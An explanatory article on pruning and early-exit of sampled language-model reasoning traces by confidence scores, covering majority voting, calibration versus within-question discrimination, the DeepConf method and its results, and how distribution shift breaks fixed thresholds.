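# Pruning sampled reasoning traces by confidence when the task changes

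## Voting over many reasoning traces, and what it means to trust a confidence score

Confidence-based pruning reduces the computation that a language model uses on a hard question. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it tends to answer multi-step questions better if it writes out its working first. The working and the answer together make up a reasoning trace. Because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, two runs on the same question can produce different traces and different answers. Running the model many times and taking a vote usually raises accuracy, but every trace requires computation. Pruning discards some of the traces, often before they finish, based on a confidence signal, which is a number used as evidence that a trace or answer is correct. But a signal that worked on one kind of question may not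 work on another.

### Majority voting and its cost

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the voting method, called self-consistency or majority voting, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They illustrate it with a school word problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns 9 × $2 = $18. Suppose a model writes five traces. Three reach $18, one forgets the baking and gets $26, and one forgets the breakfast and gets $24. A trace picked at random is right three times in five, but a majority vote over these five selects the correct answer, $18.

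V(a) is the number of traces that end in answer a, and the method returns the answer with the largest V(a). This works because there are many ways to go wrong, so wrong traces tend to reach different answers, while right ones all reach the same answer. With 40 traces per question, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The method needs answers that can be compared directly, such as numbers or option letters. Voting over essays would need a further test of whether two essays agree.

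Voting fails when too many traces make the same mistake. If four in five do, the vote returns that mistake, and more sampling only makes that outcome more certain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Switching reasoning on raised the probability in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks. This hurt voting less than one might expect, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the traces were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

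Compute grows in proportion to the number of traces, but the benefit of voting does not. If a question has only two possible answers and a model is right 60% of the time, voting over five traces raises accuracy to 68%. Reaching 90% takes about 40 traces, as Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting makes it less accurate, and five traces give 32%. Real workloads show a similar pattern. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, took 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens.

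This is why a confidence signal is attractive. In the two-answer example, Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that giving right answers twice the weight of wrong ones would reach 90% accuracy with fewer than 10 traces. The calculation assumes that the signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Halting a trace because confidence is low, or because it is high

Two quite different decisions use confidence, and it is easy to run them together.

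Pruning removes the low-confidence traces from a group. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a typical set-up in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*. They start 64 traces, pause each at 2,048 tokens, score the partial traces, and finish only the best 8. The retention ratio, the share of traces kept, is then one in eight. DeepConf, a method by Fu and colleagues, instead halts a trace as soon as its score drops below a threshold.

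The typical mistake in pruning is to halt a trace that would have reached the right answer. One such loss often does no harm. If pruning removes one of the three $18 traces in the egg problem, $18 still wins with two votes to one each for the other two answers. If it removes two, the result is a three-way tie. Bi and colleagues point out that random pruning leaves the average accuracy of the surviving traces unchanged, so a signal is useful only if it raises that average. Even if the average stays the same, a vote over fewer traces is less reliable. In the two-answer example, random pruning from 40 traces to 5 would take the vote's accuracy from 90% back to 68%.

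Early exit acts on a single trace and ends it because confidence is *high*. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as picking a point before the trace's natural end, inserting a marker that closes the reasoning, and having the model answer from what it has written so far. Many versions look at provisional answers, which the model gives when its reasoning is interrupted.

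Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example from their records. They asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The answer is 109. The full trace ran to 1,060 tokens, and provisional answers along it went as follows:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
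|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops at 512 tokens saves half the work and still gets the right answer. A rule that stops at 256 tokens returns 112, which is wrong, though full reasoning would have got the question right. The first two answers match but are both wrong, so a rule that waited only for two matching answers would have stopped at 128 tokens.

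Dong and colleagues call the share of all questions lost in this way the lost-correct risk. Accuracy can fall by at most this share, and it may fall by less because early exit sometimes stops on a right answer that the model would later have replaced with a wrong one.

A shift in confidence scores therefore affects pruning and early exit in opposite ways. If a new task raises every score without changing how often the model is right, a fixed pruning threshold halts almost no traces, which wastes tokens but loses no answers. A fixed early-exit threshold, however, stops traces too soon. If the new task lowers every score, early exit only wastes tokens, but pruning starts to discard good traces.

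### Calibration and discrimination

"The confidence score is reliable" can mean two things. One is that the score is calibrated, so stated confidence matches the observed frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

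$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

For instance, if 60 answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and another 40 have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

The Brier score is older. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not:

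$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the Brier score for weather forecasts. The original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, while the formula above runs from 0 to 1. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. That constant forecast has an ECE of zero, but it does not distinguish the rainy occasions from the dry ones.

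The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to score correct cases above incorrect ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank incorrect traces above correct ones.

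AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though calibrated scores would then be too low. Many scores computed from token probabilities aren't probabilities of being right, and some don't lie between 0 and 1. AUROC can still measure how well such a score ranks traces, but the score must be converted into a probability before its calibration can be assessed.

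### A perfectly calibrated score that can't choose between traces

A confidence score can have both good calibration and good AUROC and still be unfit for pruning. Taubenfeld and colleagues show why with a thought experiment. In a version with numbers added, there are 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, with 20 traces for each question. Each easy question has 19 correct traces, and each hard question has one. Every trace gets a score of 0.95 if its question is easy and 0.05 if its question is hard.

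The score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and its AUROC over all 2,000 traces is 0.95. But within any one question all 20 traces have the same score, so the AUROC there is 0.5. Pruning a hard question from 20 traces to 5 therefore keeps the one correct trace with probability 1/4, the same as pruning at random.

Pruning needs *within-question* discrimination, the ability to rank traces of the same question. The figure of 0.95 comes almost entirely from *between-question* discrimination, the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, proves the general point: any score that depends on the question alone has a within-question AUROC of exactly one half, since every comparison is a tie. The AUROC over all traces pooled together splits into two parts,

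$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which both traces belong to the same question. With many questions λ is tiny, so the pooled figure contains next to no information about the part that pruning uses.

Real scores behave much like the invented one. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on two sets of competition maths and one of graduate-level science. A score based on the gap between the likeliest next token and the twentieth likeliest had a pooled AUROC of 0.799. The AUROC was 0.801 for pairs from different questions, which made up 99% of the comparisons, but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question, slightly better than chance. Bulut rebuilt a published predictor that reads only the opening tokens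 of a trace. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within a problem, presumably because it was detecting which problems were hard.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked which property matters for voting. They ran nine models on four benchmarks, weighted each vote by one of four confidence signals, and measured how many fewer traces this needed than a plain vote to reach the same accuracy.

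| Confidence signal | ECE after rescaling | Same-question pairs where the correct trace scores higher | Traces saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability of the trace | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to "1" when rating its answer | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

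The best-calibrated signal saved the least. Ranking the four signals by savings gives the same order as the within-question column, but not the same order as ECE. Four signals is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

Even when confidence scores rank every correct trace above every wrong one, the vote can return the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues imagine five traces, four with the same wrong answer and a score of 1, and one with the right answer and a score of 2. If votes are weighted by score, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. Pruning to the single best trace would return the right answer, but pruning to the best three and taking an unweighted majority vote would not. The outcome therefore depends on the retention ratio as well as the confidence signal.

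Early exit usually applies one threshold to traces from all questions, so the absolute level of the confidence score matters. If the scores are too high, traces will stop too soon, even if the scores rank them well.

### When the questions change

All of these measurements describe a particular set of questions, model and settings. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a rule was tuned and those in which it is used. The subject can change, say from algebra to chemistry, or it can stay the same while the difficulty or the mix of questions changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix for conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of candidate answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the true one. If the new questions include a larger share of harder material than the old ones, the sets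 contain the true answer less often than guaranteed.

Trace length can change too, and a rule that checks at 2,048 tokens covers most of a short trace but only the opening of a long one. Answer format affects the vote itself. In Althoubi's data, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B with reasoning on matched with probability 0.26 on open-ended competition maths and 0.77 on four-option science questions, although the subject differs as well as the format. The language can also change. Zhou and colleagues found that models are more confident about the later pieces of a word than about its first piece, so a language whose words split into more pieces would probably get different average scores for that reason alone. The operator can change the model while keeping the questions the same. On the same three benchmarks, the within-question AUROC of the token-gap score was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529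 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Some pruning and early-exit rules come with a statistical guarantee, which generally depends on an assumption called exchangeability. A set of questions is exchangeable if every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this assumption, and Dong and colleagues' bound on lost-correct risk is conditional on later questions coming from the same distribution as the calibration questions. A service that tunes its threshold on maths questions and later receives law questions violates the assumption. Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that such violations are common in practice, for example when data drift over time. *WATCH* (2025) tests for exchangeability by counting a new data point that would be very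 surprising under it as evidence of a shift.

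## Computing a confidence score and pruning with it

DeepConf sets a new confidence threshold for every question, so it never applies a threshold tuned on maths to a question about law. Fu and colleagues released it in August 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. It needs no training or labelled questions, only the token probabilities that the model already computes.

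### Token confidence

Let $P_i(j)$ be the probability that the model gives to token j of its vocabulary at position i. The textbook measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H_i = -\sum_j P_i(j)\,\log P_i(j)$$

which is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. DeepConf uses token confidence instead, which looks only at the k likeliest tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

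Fu and colleagues set k to 20. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so token confidence is high when the distribution is peaked and most of the 20 candidates are very unlikely. It can't fall below log 20, about 3.0, and it has no upper limit. On HMMT 2025, a maths contest, whole-trace averages ranged from roughly 14 to 22.

It is easy to mistake token confidence for the probability of the token that the model writes. Three invented distributions show the difference:

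| Spread of probability over the top 20 tokens | Probability of the likeliest token | Entropy | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one token, 10% on a second, 0.000001% on each of the rest | 0.9 | 0.33 | 16.70 |
| 50% on each of two tokens, 0.000001% on each of the rest | 0.5 | 0.69 | 16.65 |
| 90% on one token, the other 10% shared equally by 19 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 4.99 |

The first and last distributions give their most likely token the same probability, but their token confidence differs by a factor of three. The first two have almost the same token confidence, although in the second, two tokens are equally likely to come next. If those tokens are a plus sign and a minus sign, the choice between them may decide whether the trace ends in the right answer. Token confidence also doesn't depend on which token the model writes. If the model picks the 10% token in the first distribution,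 token confidence at that position is still 16.70.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, had already argued for scoring the whole distribution. Their measure, self-certainty, is the divergence of the model's distribution from a uniform one, averaged over the n tokens of a response and all V tokens of the vocabulary:

$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_i(j)\bigr)$$

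Apart from a constant, log V, self-certainty is token confidence with k equal to the vocabulary size, V, averaged over the response. Kang and colleagues compared it with perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens written. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of fairly hard maths problems. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. Perplexity didn't clearly separate the two, and it tended to favour responses that contained no answer.

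On maths questions, picking the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a plain majority vote. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a few responses with spuriously high scores.

### From tokens to a score for the whole trace

The simplest trace score is the average over all N tokens:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

Fu and colleagues call this both "average trace confidence" and "self-certainty", although they use the top 20 tokens where Kang and colleagues used the full vocabulary. The average isn't available until the trace is finished, and it can hide a short breakdown in a long trace. For example, a 20,000-token trace with a confidence of 17 throughout, except for a muddled stretch of 500 tokens at 9, still averages 16.8.

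Group confidence is the average over a sliding window $G_i$, which holds the most recent n tokens at position i:

$$C_{G_i} = \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{t \in G_i} C_t$$

With a window of 2,048 tokens, the muddled stretch lowers group confidence to about 15.0. Fu and colleagues associate such dips with repeated words like "wait", "however" and "think again", and say the dips lead to later errors. They build three trace scores from this idea. In the formulas, $G_b$ is the 10% of windows with the lowest scores and $T_{\text{tail}}$ is the last 2,048 tokens.

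$$C_{\text{bottom-10}} = \frac{1}{|G_b|}\sum_{G_j \in G_b} C_{G_j} \qquad C_{\text{least}} = \min_{j}\, C_{G_j} \qquad C_{\text{tail}} = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{tail}}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\text{tail}}} C_t$$

Bottom-10% confidence is the mean over the tenth of windows with the lowest confidence. Lowest group confidence is the confidence of the single lowest window. Tail confidence covers only the end of the trace, where a maths solution reaches its conclusion.

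A window length that suits one task can be too long for another with shorter traces. In DeepConf's own implementation guide, *DeepConf on vLLM* (vLLM is open-source software for running language models), the program halts a trace only once it has a full window of 2,048 tokens. Traces shorter than this are therefore never halted early, and the lowest group confidence of each is its average confidence over the whole trace. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) cut the window to 64 tokens for this reason when applying DeepConf to grade-school maths and general-knowledge questions.

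Token confidence also depends on k. One of the guide's examples averages over the top 5 tokens and another over the top 20. For the first distribution in the table above, increasing k from 5 to 20 raises token confidence from 11.5 to 16.7, so a threshold computed with one setting can't be used with the other.

### Pruning finished traces and halting unfinished ones

In its offline form, DeepConf generates all the traces, ranks them by one of the scores, keeps the top 10% or the top 90%, and takes a weighted vote. If trace t has score $C_t$, the total for answer a is

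$$V(a) = \sum_{t\,:\,\text{answer}(t)=a} C_t$$

Using the scores as weights makes little difference. A trace with a score of 20 counts only 25% more than one with a score of 16. Fu and colleagues averaged accuracy over 23 combinations of model and question set, and a vote over all 512 traces scored 83.0% with or without average trace confidence as the weight. Almost any gain therefore has to come from discarding traces. Kang and colleagues avoided using scores as weights because the result depends on the scale of the score. They instead gave the trace ranked r out of N a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$, with p chosen by the user.

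Offline pruning saves no tokens, since every trace runs to its end. The online form does save tokens, and it works as follows for each question:

1. Generate 16 complete warm-up traces and compute the lowest group confidence of each.
2. Set the threshold s at a percentile of those 16 scores. DeepConf-low aims to keep the top 10% of traces, so it uses the 90th percentile. DeepConf-high aims to keep the top 90% and uses the 10th.
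3. Generate further traces one at a time. Halt a trace as soon as the average over its latest window falls below s, and exclude it from the vote.
4. After each trace, compute the leading answer's share of the total weight. Stop sampling if the share is at least 95%, or if the number of traces has reached the budget, which is 512 in the main experiments.

The names describe the share of traces kept, so DeepConf-low has the higher threshold.

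Lowest group confidence suits online use because a minimum can't rise as the trace grows. Once any window's confidence falls below s, the finished trace would also score below s, so offline pruning with the same threshold would discard it.

The guide's online example differs from the published method in its final vote. It weights each warm-up trace's vote by the trace's score, say 17, but gives each later trace's vote a weight of 1. Anyone who copies the code should weight both kinds of trace the same way.

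### A worked example

Take a contest question whose right answer is 60, with a tempting wrong answer of 48. All the numbers are invented. The 16 warm-up traces, ranked by lowest group confidence, come out like this:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 to 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.0 down to 11.9 | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| Answer | 60 | 48 | 60 five times, 48 four times, three other answers | 48 | 48 |

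A plain vote returns 48, with seven votes to six for 60. DeepConf-high sets the threshold at 11.7, between the scores ranked 14th and 15th. This removes two votes for 48, so 60 leads by six to five.

DeepConf-low sets its threshold at 15.3, between the second and third scores. Only the top two traces count in the vote, and their answers differ. The answer 60 has 16.2 of the 31.8 points, or 51%, so sampling continues.

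Trace 17 stays above the threshold for 6,000 tokens, and then the average of its latest window drops to 15.2, so the program halts it and excludes it from the vote. Trace 18 finishes with a score of 15.9 and the answer 60, which raises that answer's share to 67%. If every later survivor also answers 60 with a score of about 16, the share passes 95% after 17 more.

A new trace is equally likely to take any of the 17 ranks among the warm-up traces, so it ranks above the second-best one with probability 2/17, or 12%, and above the third-best with probability 3/17, or 18%. The threshold lies between those two, so roughly one new trace in seven survives. The run therefore ends after about 140 traces in total, most of them unfinished. A plain vote would have used 512 complete traces.

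If the second-ranked trace had also answered 60, the share would have been 100% right after the warm-up, and DeepConf-low would have stopped with only two votes.

### Gains and losses

Fu and colleagues tested five open models on four maths contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025. They also tested three of the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For each problem they generated 4,096 complete traces, drew 512 of them for each run, and averaged the results over 64 runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the offline results, with the gains first.

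| Model | Questions | Plain vote | Bottom-10%, keep 10% | Tail, keep 10% | Bottom-10%, keep 90% | Tail, keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
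| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 72.5 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 72.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 63.8 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 64.4 |

Keeping the top 10% of traces by tail confidence beat the plain vote in 16 of the 23 combinations, lost in six, and raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%. Some individual changes were much larger, in both directions. With average trace confidence and 10% retention, DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 84.3% on HMMT 2025, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 80.3% on the same problems.

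The 64 repetitions average out chance variation in which traces are chosen, but they all use the same problems. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek-8B's gain on AIME 2025 is about one and a half problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss with tail confidence on HMMT 2025 is just over one. The 12.6-point fall is nearly four problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

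On GPQA-Diamond, the only set in the study that isn't competition maths, pruning by bottom-10% confidence lowered accuracy for all three models at both retention ratios, while pruning by tail confidence raised it in every case. On HMMT 2025, however, pruning by tail confidence hurt GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy more than pruning by bottom-10% confidence did. An operator would therefore need labelled questions from the new task to know which score to use. The evidence from outside maths is narrow because all three models belong to one family, including DeepSeek-8B, which is Qwen3-8B trained further on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

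A more consistent result is that scoring traces on their early tokens alone works poorly. When Fu and colleagues used only the first 10% of each trace's tokens and kept the top-scoring tenth of traces, average accuracy fell to 81.9%, below the plain vote. They say early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore plans, and so give little sign of whether the trace will succeed. A rule that prunes very early to save more tokens has to rely on this weaker evidence.

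The best retention ratio varies as well. Fu and colleagues tried five ratios with lowest group confidence and recorded the best accuracy that each reached at any number of traces up to 512:

| Model and contest | Plain vote | Keep 90% | Keep 75% | Keep 50% | Keep 25% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 77.9 |
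| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 64.4 |

The first two rows use the same problems and confidence score, and their closely related models have the same plain-vote accuracy. As pruning gets stricter, accuracy rises steadily for one model and falls almost as steadily for the other. Further training was evidently enough to reverse the effect.

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer, which they call "confidently wrong" and list as a key limitation. This explanation describes what happened to the vote, but not why wrong traces ranked highest in confidence for these models and questions.

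The proposed remedy is to keep 90% of the traces. With lowest group confidence as the score, keeping 90% changed the best accuracy by between −0.21 and +0.73 points across the 20 combinations of model and maths contest. Keeping 10% raised accuracy by up to 9.38 points in 12 combinations and lowered it by up to 4.69 points in the other eight.

The 90% setting isn't safe with every score, though. With bottom-10% confidence, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by three points. Discarding a random tenth of 512 traces would hardly affect a vote, so on questions where the vote was close, the discarded traces must have included disproportionately many right answers.

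### Where the token savings come from

The largest saving was on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B. DeepConf-low used 49 million tokens, 84.7% fewer than the plain vote's 323 million, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Across all the tests, DeepConf-low saved between 44% and 85% of tokens, and DeepConf-high saved between 17% and 59%. Accuracy sometimes fell, as with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, where DeepConf-low saved 53% of tokens but accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 78.1%.

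Two mechanisms produce these savings, halting weak traces and stopping once an answer has 95% of the vote. Fu and colleagues also ran DeepConf with the 95% rule turned off, which makes it possible to separate them. Token counts are in millions:

| Model and contest | Variant | Plain vote | Halting only | Halting and 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | DeepConf-low | 355 | 151 | 78 |
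| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | DeepConf-low | 200 | 140 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | DeepConf-high | 200 | 194 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | DeepConf-high | 409 | 368 | 278 |

DeepConf-high, the safe setting with 90% retention, is likely to save few tokens through pruning itself. Halting low-confidence traces saved 3% of tokens with Qwen3-32B and 10% with GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the savings came from stopping at 95% agreement, which doesn't need a confidence score. That rule saved 106 of the 112 million tokens saved with Qwen3-32B, and 90 of the 131 million with GPT-OSS-120B. The plain vote in the comparison always used 512 traces, and it would presumably have saved a good part of the same tokens if it had also stopped at 95% agreement.

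The token reduction also depends on the trace budget, because the 16 warm-up traces always run to the end. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the 95% rule cut DeepConf-low's tokens by 53% with a budget of 512 traces but by only 15% with a budget of 32, half of which are warm-up traces.

Using fewer warm-up traces makes the threshold less reliable. On HMMT 2025, DeepSeek-8B reached 79.0% with offline pruning, and 76.8%, 77.6% and 78.2% with online pruning using 8, 16 and 32 warm-up traces. In most other cases, the gap was under one point.

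### What a threshold reset for each question can correct

Confidence levels differ a great deal between tasks, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, computed token confidence for DeepSeek-8B on five kinds of question and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1:

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
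|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.909 | 62.8% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.843 | 40.4% |
| HLE (expert questions from many fields) | 0.726 | 6.3% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 0.680 | 63.9% |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.674 | 76.2% |

The model was least confident on the legal questions, which it answered correctly most often. A fixed threshold set just below its usual confidence on AIME would halt most of the legal traces.

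Resetting the threshold for each question removes this problem. Suppose a change of subject lowers every score in the worked example by 3. The old threshold of 15.3 would halt all 16 traces, since the best now scores 13.2. Recomputing the percentile gives a threshold of 12.3, which keeps the same two traces as before. If every score rises by 4 instead, the old threshold would let 15 of the 16 traces through, while a recomputed one would again keep two.

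This works on any task because the warm-up traces and the later traces are independent samples from the same model on the same question, which makes them exchangeable even if the operator has never seen a similar question. About one new trace in seven should survive pruning, whatever the subject.

However, the reset controls only how many traces survive. DeepConf-low keeps about the same share of traces whether most of them are right or all of them are wrong. The reset also doesn't adjust settings that stay fixed across questions, such as the window length and the retention ratio.

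Most importantly, resetting the threshold doesn't help when the new task leads wrong traces to score higher than correct ones. Resetting removes the differences in confidence between questions, so pruning depends only on how the score ranks traces within a question. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar score ranked them barely better than chance. Suppose that in the worked example the confident traces tend to answer 48 and the hesitant ones 60. The 16 scores are the same, so the threshold is still 15.3 and the program halts just as many traces. The surviving traces then agree on 48, its share of the vote passes 95%, and DeepConf returns the wrong answer. The warm-up traces have no labels, so they can't be used to detect the error.

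## Why confidence and correctness come apart on a new task

Pruning improves the surviving traces only if it keeps correct traces at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose a share p of a question's traces is correct, and pruning keeps a fraction c of the correct traces and a fraction w of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the kept traces is then

$$p' = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)\,w}$$

which exceeds p only if c is greater than w. In terms of odds, pruning multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong traces by c/w.

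Suppose a fraction p = 0.4 of the sampled traces are correct, and pruning keeps a fraction c of the correct traces and w of the wrong ones. With c = 0.6 and w = 0.2, accuracy among the remaining traces rises to 0.24/0.36, or 67%. With c = 0.2 and w = 0.3, it falls to 0.08/0.26, or 31%. Pruning discards most of the traces in both cases (64% and 74%), so an operator who tracked only token costs would think it had worked both times.

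A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that c exceeds w at the chosen threshold. For example, ten traces ranked by confidence might have a wrong one at the top, then five right ones, then four wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.8, because right traces rank above wrong ones in 20 of the 25 pairs. Keeping the top six gives five right answers, but keeping only the top one gives a wrong answer.

### A vote that pruning reverses

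Suppose that 100 traces answer a question whose correct answer is 60. Forty of them answer 60, thirty answer 48, and the other thirty are scattered over many values. The plain vote returns 60. Pruning with c = 0.2 and w = 0.3, as in the second case above, leaves eight votes for 60 and nine for 48, so the vote returns 48.

More generally, let $N_A$ traces give the right answer and $N_B$ the most popular wrong one, and let $w_B$ be the rate at which pruning keeps that wrong answer. The right answer stays ahead of it if

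$$N_A\,c > N_B\,w_B$$

In the example, 60 starts ahead four to three, so it loses once $w_B$ is more than a third larger than $c$.

Pruning can make the vote wrong even while it raises average accuracy. Suppose it keeps half of the traces that give the correct answer, 60, along with 80% of those that answer 48 and 10% of the rest. This leaves 20, 24 and 3 traces, respectively. Accuracy rises from 40% to 43%, but 48 now wins the vote. Pruning removes most of the scattered errors, which were too spread out to win, but keeps most of the traces that agree on 48.

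Most votes aren't this close. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied DeepConf-style filters to 128 traces per question and found that they barely changed the majority vote, except when they kept only 10% of the traces, or about 13. Althoubi found a similar result for votes weighted by confidence. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, the weighted vote agreed with the plain one 98.5% of the time, and was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. None of the 280 showed a significant improvement. That experiment used eight traces per problem and didn't test filtering.

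### When the scores move and the threshold doesn't

The simplest failure occurs when the overall level of the scores changes. Suppose correct traces score 17 on average and wrong ones 16, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 16.5 keeps 69% of the correct traces and 31% of the wrong ones, which raises the share of correct traces from 40% to 60%.

A new task then lowers every score by 3. The AUROC is still 0.76, but the old threshold now keeps 0.6% of the correct traces and 0.02% of the wrong ones. Although c/w is very high, only one or two of the 512 traces remain on average, and about a quarter of questions have none left.

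Changing the model can also have this effect. Althoubi trained a score that combines six signals on one family of models and applied it to another. The ranking stayed mostly intact, with an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864 in five of the six transfers. However, a score fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3. Resetting the threshold corrects a change that only shifts the level of the scores, but it doesn't correct the remaining mechanisms, which alter the ranking.

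### Certainty about wording

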